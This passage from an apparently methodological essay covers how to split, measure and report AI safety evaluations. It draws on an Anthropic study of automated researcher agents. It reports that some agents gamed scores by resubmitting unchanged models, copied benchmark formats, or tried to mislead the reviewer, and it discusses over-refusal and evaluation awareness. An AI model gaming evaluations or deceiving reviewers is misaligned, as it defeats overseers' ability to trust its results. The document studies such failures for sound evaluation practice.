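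In another dataset, AgentDojo-Traj, Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a lookup table containing only each tool's usual label. It reached an F1 score of 0.901 in detecting unsafe actions (F1 combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that are correct). They had kept all the steps of an interaction on the same side of the split, but this did not prevent leakage because interactions in the same domain shared tools. When they held out whole domains, the score fell to 0.495.

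A model may not use a cue that is present in the data. Developers can test whether it does by comparing its decisions on matched pairs that differ only in the cue. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did this on 64 steps from AgentDojo-Traj, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the guard. Rewriting a tag that marks text from outside sources lowered the share of steps the guard blocked by 8.3 percentage points. Replacing tool names with meaningless ones raised that share by 11.5 points.

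Because the guard can give different answers to the same input, they repeated every call and included a placebo edit that changed only the spacing. Both effects remained after they subtracted the placebo's effect. The corresponding changes for GPT-5.6 Luna were 0 and 1 point, so a cue that affects one model may not affect another. No independent reviewer checked that the edits preserved the meaning of each step, so some of the changes may have been justified.

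Developers also need to search for near-duplicates across the split. *Spatial Atlas* (Sharma, 2026) describes a research agent that is told to look for shared identifiers, identical rows, suspicious time order and identical files. These checks take little compute, but nobody has measured how many leaks they find, and they would miss a reworded scenario. In the household study by Choi and colleagues, 30% of the action templates in the photograph test appeared word for word in training, but 89% had a close match there.

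The office developers could measure what share of near-duplicates their search finds by planting some. They would reword 20 training episodes, add them temporarily to the test set, and run the search. If it finds 14 of the 20 (70%) along with 35 real near-duplicates, the test set probably contains about 50 real ones (35 / 0.7), provided that the planted copies are about as hard to find as the real ones.

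Finally, the developers should score some very simple policies, because a trained model that barely beats one has not learned much. An assistant that confessed to a mistake in every episode would be right in 2,000 of the 2,500 office episodes, or 80%. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on episodes with and without a mistake, would be only 50%. In an environment about harmful requests, the equivalent policy is to refuse everything. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that labelling every step unsafe gave an F1 score of 0.836 on one agent dataset, because 525 of its 731 steps were unsafe.

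### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, tested a similar design under heavy pressure. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the researchers. Each agent read the literature, wrote a program to train a small open model against one kind of misbehaviour, received a score and tried to improve it. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

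The ten problems were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The agents proposed 1,601 training methods in total, so some were bound to score well by luck or by exploiting a weakness in a benchmark.

For each problem, the agents optimised three to five benchmarks together. Let $c_b$ be the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closes on benchmark $b$. The objective was the geometric mean over all $B$ benchmarks:

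$$\left(\prod_{b=1}^{B} c_b\right)^{1/B}.$$

A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0, while an ordinary average would give it 60%. So the agents could not succeed by improving only on the easiest benchmark.

For each problem, a further benchmark stayed hidden, and it had to involve the same mechanism as the optimised benchmarks but different material. Chen and colleagues require the same mechanism because fixing one fault may not fix another. For example, a model that lies under pressure has a different fault from a model that lies because it was instructed to. The hidden benchmark tested new scenarios for two of the ten problems, a new domain for six, and both a new domain and a new task format for the other two. The final test was the Petri audit, which they did not use to select anything.

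The test data were stored under a separate user account, which the operating system blocked the agents from reading. An evaluator returned only summary scores. Another model read the code of each method before training and rejected any method that used benchmark data. The agents also had to describe each method in writing before they saw its result, so they could not invent a rationale afterwards.

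A later review of the agents' transcripts flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, though it may have missed others. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In the rest, it copied a benchmark's format in its training data, which is deliberate template overlap, or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported method.

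The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The selected methods also did better in the Petri audit in almost every comparison, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Optimising a single benchmark worked much less well. When one team optimised only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, the method closed −11.9% and 2.0%, so the model got worse on one of them. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimising a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three teams' respective benchmarks. On the measures that a team had not optimised, the average change from its winning method was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

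These experiments undermine the study's own claim that the agents could not overfit a benchmark because they never saw its test examples. Hiding the examples does not prevent gains specific to one benchmark. The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimising and received a score after each attempt. The benchmarks were also public, so file permissions could not hide what kind of questions they contained.

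For two problems, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different places in the ranking. The audit scores range from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Rank on the optimised benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods at the top of the ranking did little or no better in the audit than those in the middle. The lowest-ranked deception method had improved slightly on its benchmarks but did worse than the untrained model in the audit. Chen and colleagues leave open where the gains stop, since four methods per problem are too few to tell. The results are still a good reason to keep a test that nobody optimises for.

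The study also shows why a check on harmless requests is necessary. Among the methods optimised on HarmBench alone, those that failed this check closed 80% of the gap on average, compared with 29% for those that passed. In a separate week-long run on a larger model, the agents optimised ten kinds of safety together. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6, while the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. This run used the Petri audit as its target, so Petri could not serve as an independent test of the results.

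Some hidden benchmarks were less independent of the optimised ones than others. For power seeking, the agents optimised scores on some of the text-adventure games in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, and the hidden test used other games from it. For privacy, the hidden test was the part of PrivaCI-Bench about GDPR, the European data protection law, and the optimised set also drew on PrivaCI-Bench. Chen and colleagues split a benchmark when they could not find a separate one. The hidden tests contain new scenarios, but they may share authors, format and style with the optimised sets.

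Similarly, the agents working on deception optimised three parts of a single benchmark, MASK. But their hidden test was a separate benchmark, DeceptionBench, so the improvement on it is better evidence than the improvement on the held-out games.

### What strict splits cost

Assigning whole groups to splits can leave very few groups for the test. Ban and colleagues put 49 of their 70 form templates into training, 10 into validation and 11 into the test. The test has 1,100 filled forms, but moving one template in or out would change a subject's share of the test by about 9 percentage points.

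The mix of subjects differed greatly between the training and test forms. Government and immigration forms made up 26.5% of the training templates, and business forms another 16.3%, but the test contained neither. The share of finance and utility forms rose from 12% in training to 36% in the test. The training forms had between one and eight regions and the test forms only four to six, so the test does not measure how well a system reads the simplest or the most complex forms. Ban and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the subjects and layouts that the test covers.

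Some of this imbalance was avoidable. Government and immigration forms accounted for 14 of the 70 templates, so a proportional test set of 11 templates would have included about two. Developers can balance the most important characteristic first and then assign groups at random within each category. But 11 templates cannot match the whole collection on subject, language, difficulty and layout at the same time.

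Even with more groups, a split by scenario can leave the training and test sets with different mixes of scenarios. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) trained agents to judge when information is out of date and they need to look it up again. It used 50 scenarios for training and 26 for testing. Scenarios in which information goes out of date quickly, such as live sports scores, made up 20% of the training scenarios but 46% of the test ones. If training helps more with one kind of scenario than another, the average gain depends on this mix.

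The best remedy is to write more seed scenarios and fewer fillings. The office developers could produce the same 2,000 episodes from 50 seed scenarios, with 4 templates each and 10 fillings per template. They could then hold out 10 seed scenarios and still have 40 for training. Thinking of 40 more ways for an office assistant to go wrong takes time, but the added scenarios also make the training data more varied.

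Chen and colleagues published their code and named their hidden benchmarks, which makes their study much easier for outsiders to check. It also makes those benchmarks less useful as hidden tests, because the next automated researcher with web access can look up which ones they were.

An audit like Petri avoids part of this problem because other teams can repeat the procedure without having the original scenarios, though their results will also depend on which model conducts the audit. For a fixed test, the office developers could publish a cryptographic hash of the scenarios before training. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the scenarios. When the developers retire the test, they can release the scenarios so that outsiders can check them against the hash and search them for leaks.

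## How to report the results

A strict split often leaves only a handful of groups in the test, and a large number of episodes can hide this. For example, the office developers' 400 test episodes came from only 8 templates. If they report that their assistant hid its mistakes in 20% of 400 episodes, most readers will assume the figure is accurate to within a few points, when it is much less precise.

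### What 400 episodes are worth

Fillings of one template share the situation, the temptation and most of the wording, so their results tend to agree. If the assistant hides its mistake in the first 20 fillings, it will probably do the same in the 21st, and running the 21st adds little information.

The usual measure of this agreement is the intra-class correlation, $\rho$. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

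$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}_{\text{between}}}{\text{Var}_{\text{between}} + \text{Var}_{\text{within}}}.$$

It is 0 if knowing the template does not help to predict the result, and 1 if all fillings of a template give the same result. With $n$ episodes and $m$ per template, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

This is the number of independent episodes that would give an equally precise average. The denominator is called the design effect and comes from survey research. If the templates have different numbers of fillings, the average number is a reasonable substitute for $m$.

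In the test on new templates, the office developers have 50 fillings of each of 8 templates. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the 400 episodes are worth $400 / (1 + 49 \times 0.3) \approx 25$. At a misbehaviour rate of 20%, the standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{25}} = 8 \text{ points}, \quad \text{not} \quad \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{400}} = 2 \text{ points}.$$

The untrained assistant's rate of 30% has a standard error of about 9 points. If the developers treat the two rates as independent, their 10-point gain has a standard error of about 12 points and a 95% confidence interval from −14 to 34 points.

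The value of 0.3 is an assumption. *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports a within-prompt correlation of 0.258 for 120 prompts, each put to four language models five times, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that even with a correlation of 0.1, a safety benchmark with 25 prompts per template has an effective sample size of about 29% of its nominal size.

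*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,690 multiple-choice questions about maintaining industrial equipment, all generated from 118 rules written by experts. For the 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant action, the paper estimates a correlation within a rule of 0.896, which makes them equivalent to about 130 independent questions. Intervals calculated directly from the results for each rule were 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which corresponds to about 500 independent questions. The two estimates don't agree, but both are far below 5,180. A test that treated the questions as independent gave a p-value of 0.15 for the difference between the top two models, while a test that grouped them by rule gave 0.51.

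Because the formula is so sensitive to $\rho$, it is better to calculate the standard error directly from the groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to do this for language models. On two reading tests with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP and 1.10 times for RACE-H, so developers can't apply one test's correction to another.

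Running each episode several times helps even less than adding fillings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same answers ten times. On one benchmark, the ten judgements gave as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the same reason, *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, treats its 225 short scenarios, not its 6,750 runs, as the sample. Counting the runs would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

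### Comparing the models template by template

Much of the 12-point standard error comes from some templates being harder than others. Both versions of the assistant faced the same templates, so the developers can calculate the gain within each one and then average. These are invented results that match the overall rates of 30% and 20%:

| Template | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
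| Hidden before training | 70% | 62% | 44% | 30% | 16% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Hidden after training | 72% | 28% | 30% | 20% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Gain in points | −2 | 34 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The average gain is still 10 points. The eight gains have a standard deviation $s$ of 11.3 points, so with $k = 8$ templates the standard error is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} = \frac{11.3}{\sqrt{8}} = 4 \text{ points},$$

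a third of what it was. Miller calls this kind of reduction "free", because it requires no new data. Applying the ordinary design effect to such a comparison would be a mistake. As *Who Gets Named* points out, when every model answers the same prompts, grouping by prompt makes the comparison between models more precise.

Pairing does not make the episodes independent, because the gain can also vary between templates. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore calculated the design effect from the paired differences. It compared the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. In nearly all resamples, the benchmark was too small to separate five or six of the pairs.

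A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which assumes that the standard error is well known, but eight gains give only a rough estimate of it. The $t$-distribution allows for this by raising the multiplier to 2.36, which widens the interval from 2 to 18 points to 0.5 to 19.5. This still assumes that the gains are roughly normally distributed. Template B accounts for much of the average gain, which would be 6.6 points without it. The training probably helped on new templates of this kind, but the developers know very little about how much.

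Resampling whole templates, a common alternative, is also unreliable when there are few of them. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) compared a scaffolded agent that answers business questions from databases with a larger model that had no scaffolding. The agent's success rate on the 80 test tasks was 23.7 percentage points higher. Resampling the tasks gave an interval of 11.2 to 37.5 points for this difference, but the tasks came from only 10 template families, and resampling the families gave an interval of −12.5 to 56.2. Lee warns that 10 families are too few for family-level resampling to give a reliable interval, and treats the second result as evidence that the first interval is too narrow.

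The best way to narrow the interval is to write more templates. However many fillings the developers add, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of templates divided by $\rho$, which is $8 / 0.3 \approx 27$ here. With 500 fillings per template, the 4,000 episodes would have an effective sample size of only 26.5. Spreading 400 episodes over 40 unrelated templates, with 10 fillings each, would raise it to 108.

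The advantage of adding templates over adding fillings is smaller for the paired gain, because pairing has already removed the differences in difficulty. Assuming fillings vary independently within a template, unlimited fillings of the same 8 templates would lower the standard error from 4 points to about 3.1. Doubling the number of templates instead would lower it to 2.8.

Templates from the same seed scenario are also related, so a claim about new kinds of mistake needs an analysis that treats each seed scenario as one unit. The office developers held out only two seed scenarios. If the gains on these were 7 points and 1 point, the average would be 4 points and the standard error 3. With two groups, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 12.7, so the interval would run from −34 to 42 points.

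### The share of the gap closed

A gain in points is hard to compare across benchmarks, because a model that already behaves well in 97% of cases can improve by at most 3 points. The share of the gap closed, which Chen and colleagues used to score their automated researchers, avoids this problem:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}.$$

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and the optimum is the best possible score. The untrained office assistant admitted 70% of its mistakes, and the optimum is 100%, so the gap is 30 percentage points. On new templates, the trained assistant admitted 80%, so training closed $10/30$, or 33%, of the gap. Training closed 93% of the gap on new fillings and 13% on new seed scenarios. A negative value means the model got worse.

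The measure becomes unstable when the gap is small. If a model starts at 98%, one point gained by chance closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues therefore used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 90%. *Safety Direction Adapter*, which repairs the safety that models lose in fine-tuning, reports a similar ratio only where the loss exceeds 1 point. It measures recovery against the original model, so the ratio can exceed 100%. In one family of models, fine-tuning had lowered safety by 4.9 points and the patch raised it by 8.5, a recovery of about 173%. A report should therefore state the optimum and also give the scores in points.

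As described earlier, Chen and colleagues combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is 0 if any benchmark fails to improve. It also punishes a very small improvement. Suppose a method closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks. The ordinary average is 55%, but the geometric mean is

$$(0.80 \times 0.80 \times 0.05)^{1/3} \approx 32\%.$$

The geometric mean multiplies the shares together, so doubling the smallest share raises the mean by the same factor as doubling any other. Here, raising the third benchmark's share from 5% to 10% increases the geometric mean from 32% to 40%, but increases the ordinary average by less than 2 percentage points.

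Such strict scoring suits three to five benchmarks that all have room for improvement. It worked badly when Chen and colleagues scored ten kinds of safety together, because most were already close to the best score and a single kind that didn't improve would have reduced the combined score to zero. They changed the score to the geometric mean over the kinds that improved, multiplied by the share of kinds that improved. A score of 20 could then mean that all ten improved by about 20%, or that fewer improved by more. Readers need the separate results to tell which.

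### The best of many versions

So far, the office developers have trained one assistant. If they train many and report the best, they partly select for luck, which makes the reported score too high on average.

Suppose all the versions are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error $\sigma$. The best of 10 versions will score about $1.5\sigma$ too high on average, the best of 150 about $2.6\sigma$ and the best of 1,000 about $3.2\sigma$. For the office assistant, $\sigma$ might be 3 points. This is less than the 4 points above because all versions share the same baseline. The best of 150 versions would then appear about 8 points better than it is, which is most of the reported 10-point gain.

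Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison with human researchers. For each problem, the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven problems, or about four per problem. The agents therefore had many more chances to score well by luck.

The bias is usually smaller than these figures suggest, because real methods differ in quality and similar methods tend to make similar errors. But the developers cannot tell from the same scores how much of the winner's lead was luck. If they used a test set to choose a version, they need another set to certify it, such as Chen and colleagues' Petri audit, and they should score the winner on that set only once.

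A lower score on a final test set may mean that its tasks are harder, so it does not prove that selection inflated the development score. Lee used one set of 80 tasks repeatedly during development and another set once at the end. The agent's success rate was 20 points lower on the final set. Harder tasks probably explain most of that drop, because the larger comparison model, which the reuse could have helped much less, fell by 17.5 points.

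### A table for the results

The office developers could report their main results in one table with a row for each test level. All the figures are invented. The first three rows use the earlier results, and the fourth is for an honesty test built by an outside group. Arrows show the change from before to after training.

| Test | Groups | Mistakes hidden | Gain in points (95% interval) | Shared with training | Harmless requests refused | Tasks done correctly | Mentions being tested |
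|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fillings | 24 templates | 30% → 2% | 28 (16 to 40) | Templates | 1% → 1% | 92% → 92% | 12% → 41% |
| New templates | 8 templates | 30% → 20% | 10 (0.5 to 19.5) | Seed scenarios | 1% → 2% | 92% → 91% | 12% → 38% |
| New seed scenarios | 2 seed scenarios | 30% → 26% | 4 (−34 to 42) | Authors, generator and scorer | 1% → 2% | 91% → 90% | 11% → 37% |
| Outside honesty test | 100 scenarios | 24% → 21% | 3 (−5 to 11) | Nothing found | 2% → 7% | 88% → 84% | 9% → 25% |

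The columns on refusals and completed tasks come from episodes at the same level in which the assistant has made no mistake. They matter most in the last row, where the rise in refusals may explain some of the 3-point gain, because an assistant that refuses a task cannot make a mistake in it and then hide the mistake. The assistant also mentions tests much more often after training, at every level. This is a reason to run the realistic versions of the scenarios, though the mentions don't measure how much awareness of being tested changed the results.

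If these columns were combined into one overall score, a large gain in honesty could make up for an assistant refusing a tenth of its work. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes a separate limit for each critical kind of error, chosen before anyone sees the test results. That proposal is theoretical, but Chen and colleagues applied such limits in their runs on larger models. They rejected any method that significantly increased evaluation awareness or refusals of harmless requests, whatever its safety score.

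Reporting only that a method passed a capability check can hide a substantial drop in performance. All ten of Chen and colleagues' final methods passed a check on general capability, but their scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, all fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. With 200 prompts, the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Publishing the change in score with its uncertainty interval lets readers judge whether the drop is acceptable.

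A perfect result also needs an interval. Kaur calculates that if a model produces no harmful output on 520 independent prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.57% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). By the same method, 400 office episodes without a hidden mistake would give a limit of 0.75%. But these episodes come from 8 templates. If the assistant either always or never hides its mistake in a given template, the developers have only 8 independent results, and the limit is

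$$1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 31\%.$$

The true limit is probably somewhere in between. The developers cannot estimate $\rho$ from a test with no failures, so they would have to use the untrained assistant's results as a guide.

### Matching the words to the evidence

The first row of the table supports a claim such as "the assistant now admits nearly all its mistakes in the 24 scenarios it practised". For this claim, the 24 templates are the whole population, so the uncertainty comes only from the fillings, and the interval shrinks from 16–40 points to about 23–33 points. "We fixed these scenarios" is a fair summary, and that may be all the company needs if those scenarios are the ones that trouble customers.

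The developers could add, based on the second row, that the assistant probably admits more of the same mistakes in other situations too, though by an uncertain amount. The table does not support the claim that "the assistant behaves more honestly". The third row is almost uninformative, and the interval in the fourth includes zero.

To support the broader claim, the table would need to show something like a gain of 12 points on 40 new seed scenarios, with an interval from 8 to 16, and a similar gain on the outside test. Refusals would be about the same as before training, and the gain would persist in versions of the scenarios that resemble real work. Even then, "more honestly in office work" would be safer wording unless the developers had also tested other kinds of task.

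Some researchers already limit their claims in this way. *Safety Direction Adapter* claims only "within-suite generalization". It also reports over-refusal and general capability alongside safety, and does not claim that the patch resists attackers who adapt to it. Singh and colleagues report their score both with and without the test rows whose text also appeared in training.

Lee disclosed that five phrases in the agent's hand-written vocabulary matched all 16 ambiguous test tasks and could only have come from the test set. Lee removed them before the final run but still describes the test as "a single frozen evaluation with disclosed prior exposure", because knowledge of the tasks might have influenced other decisions.

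Lee had also decided in advance to write "outperforms" only if the interval for a comparison excluded zero. The rule specified an interval based on tasks, so the word stayed in the paper's title even though the interval based on template families included zero. Lee discloses this and says that the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. A safety developer can avoid the problem by stating in advance what wording a result would justify and how tasks will be grouped to calculate the interval.

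### Existing checklists and the objection of cost

Existing checklists cover parts of this table. REFORMS, the reporting standard described earlier, covers leakage, including tests that do not represent the cases in the claim. The conference checklist appended to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) covers what authors should report about their error bars, including what variation they capture, how they were calculated and what was assumed. The office developers could satisfy these items by clearly describing the wrong interval, one that treats the 400 episodes as independent. Miller's suggested table would make the problem visible because it gives the number of groups next to the number of questions.

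The closest match is Kaur's 22-field template for reporting safety tests in which a model produced no harmful output. It has fields for the unit of analysis, the correlation within groups, the effective sample size and an interval that accounts for grouping. It lacks fields for overlap with the training data, refusals of harmless requests and lost capability, which reports on safety environments also need.

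Current practice falls well short of such templates. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. None of the documents described how the trials depended on each other. One of the nine, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which is the rate users would experience.

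To calculate clustered and paired intervals, developers need only a column that identifies each episode's group and free software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library. Running the untrained model on every test takes computing time, but they can't measure the gain from training without it. They can save some of that time by running fewer fillings and repeats, which add little.

New scenarios are the real expense. The developers can estimate how many they need before writing any. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $\delta$ points, they need roughly

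$$k = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

independent groups, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gains between groups. With the 11.3 points from the office example, a 10-point gain requires about 10 groups and a 4-point gain about 63. If a seed scenario costs as much as the commissioned tasks that Barber and Denain heard about, 63 of them would cost between $12,600 and $126,000. A small team may reasonably decide that this is too much. It can still publish the narrower claim about the scenarios it has.
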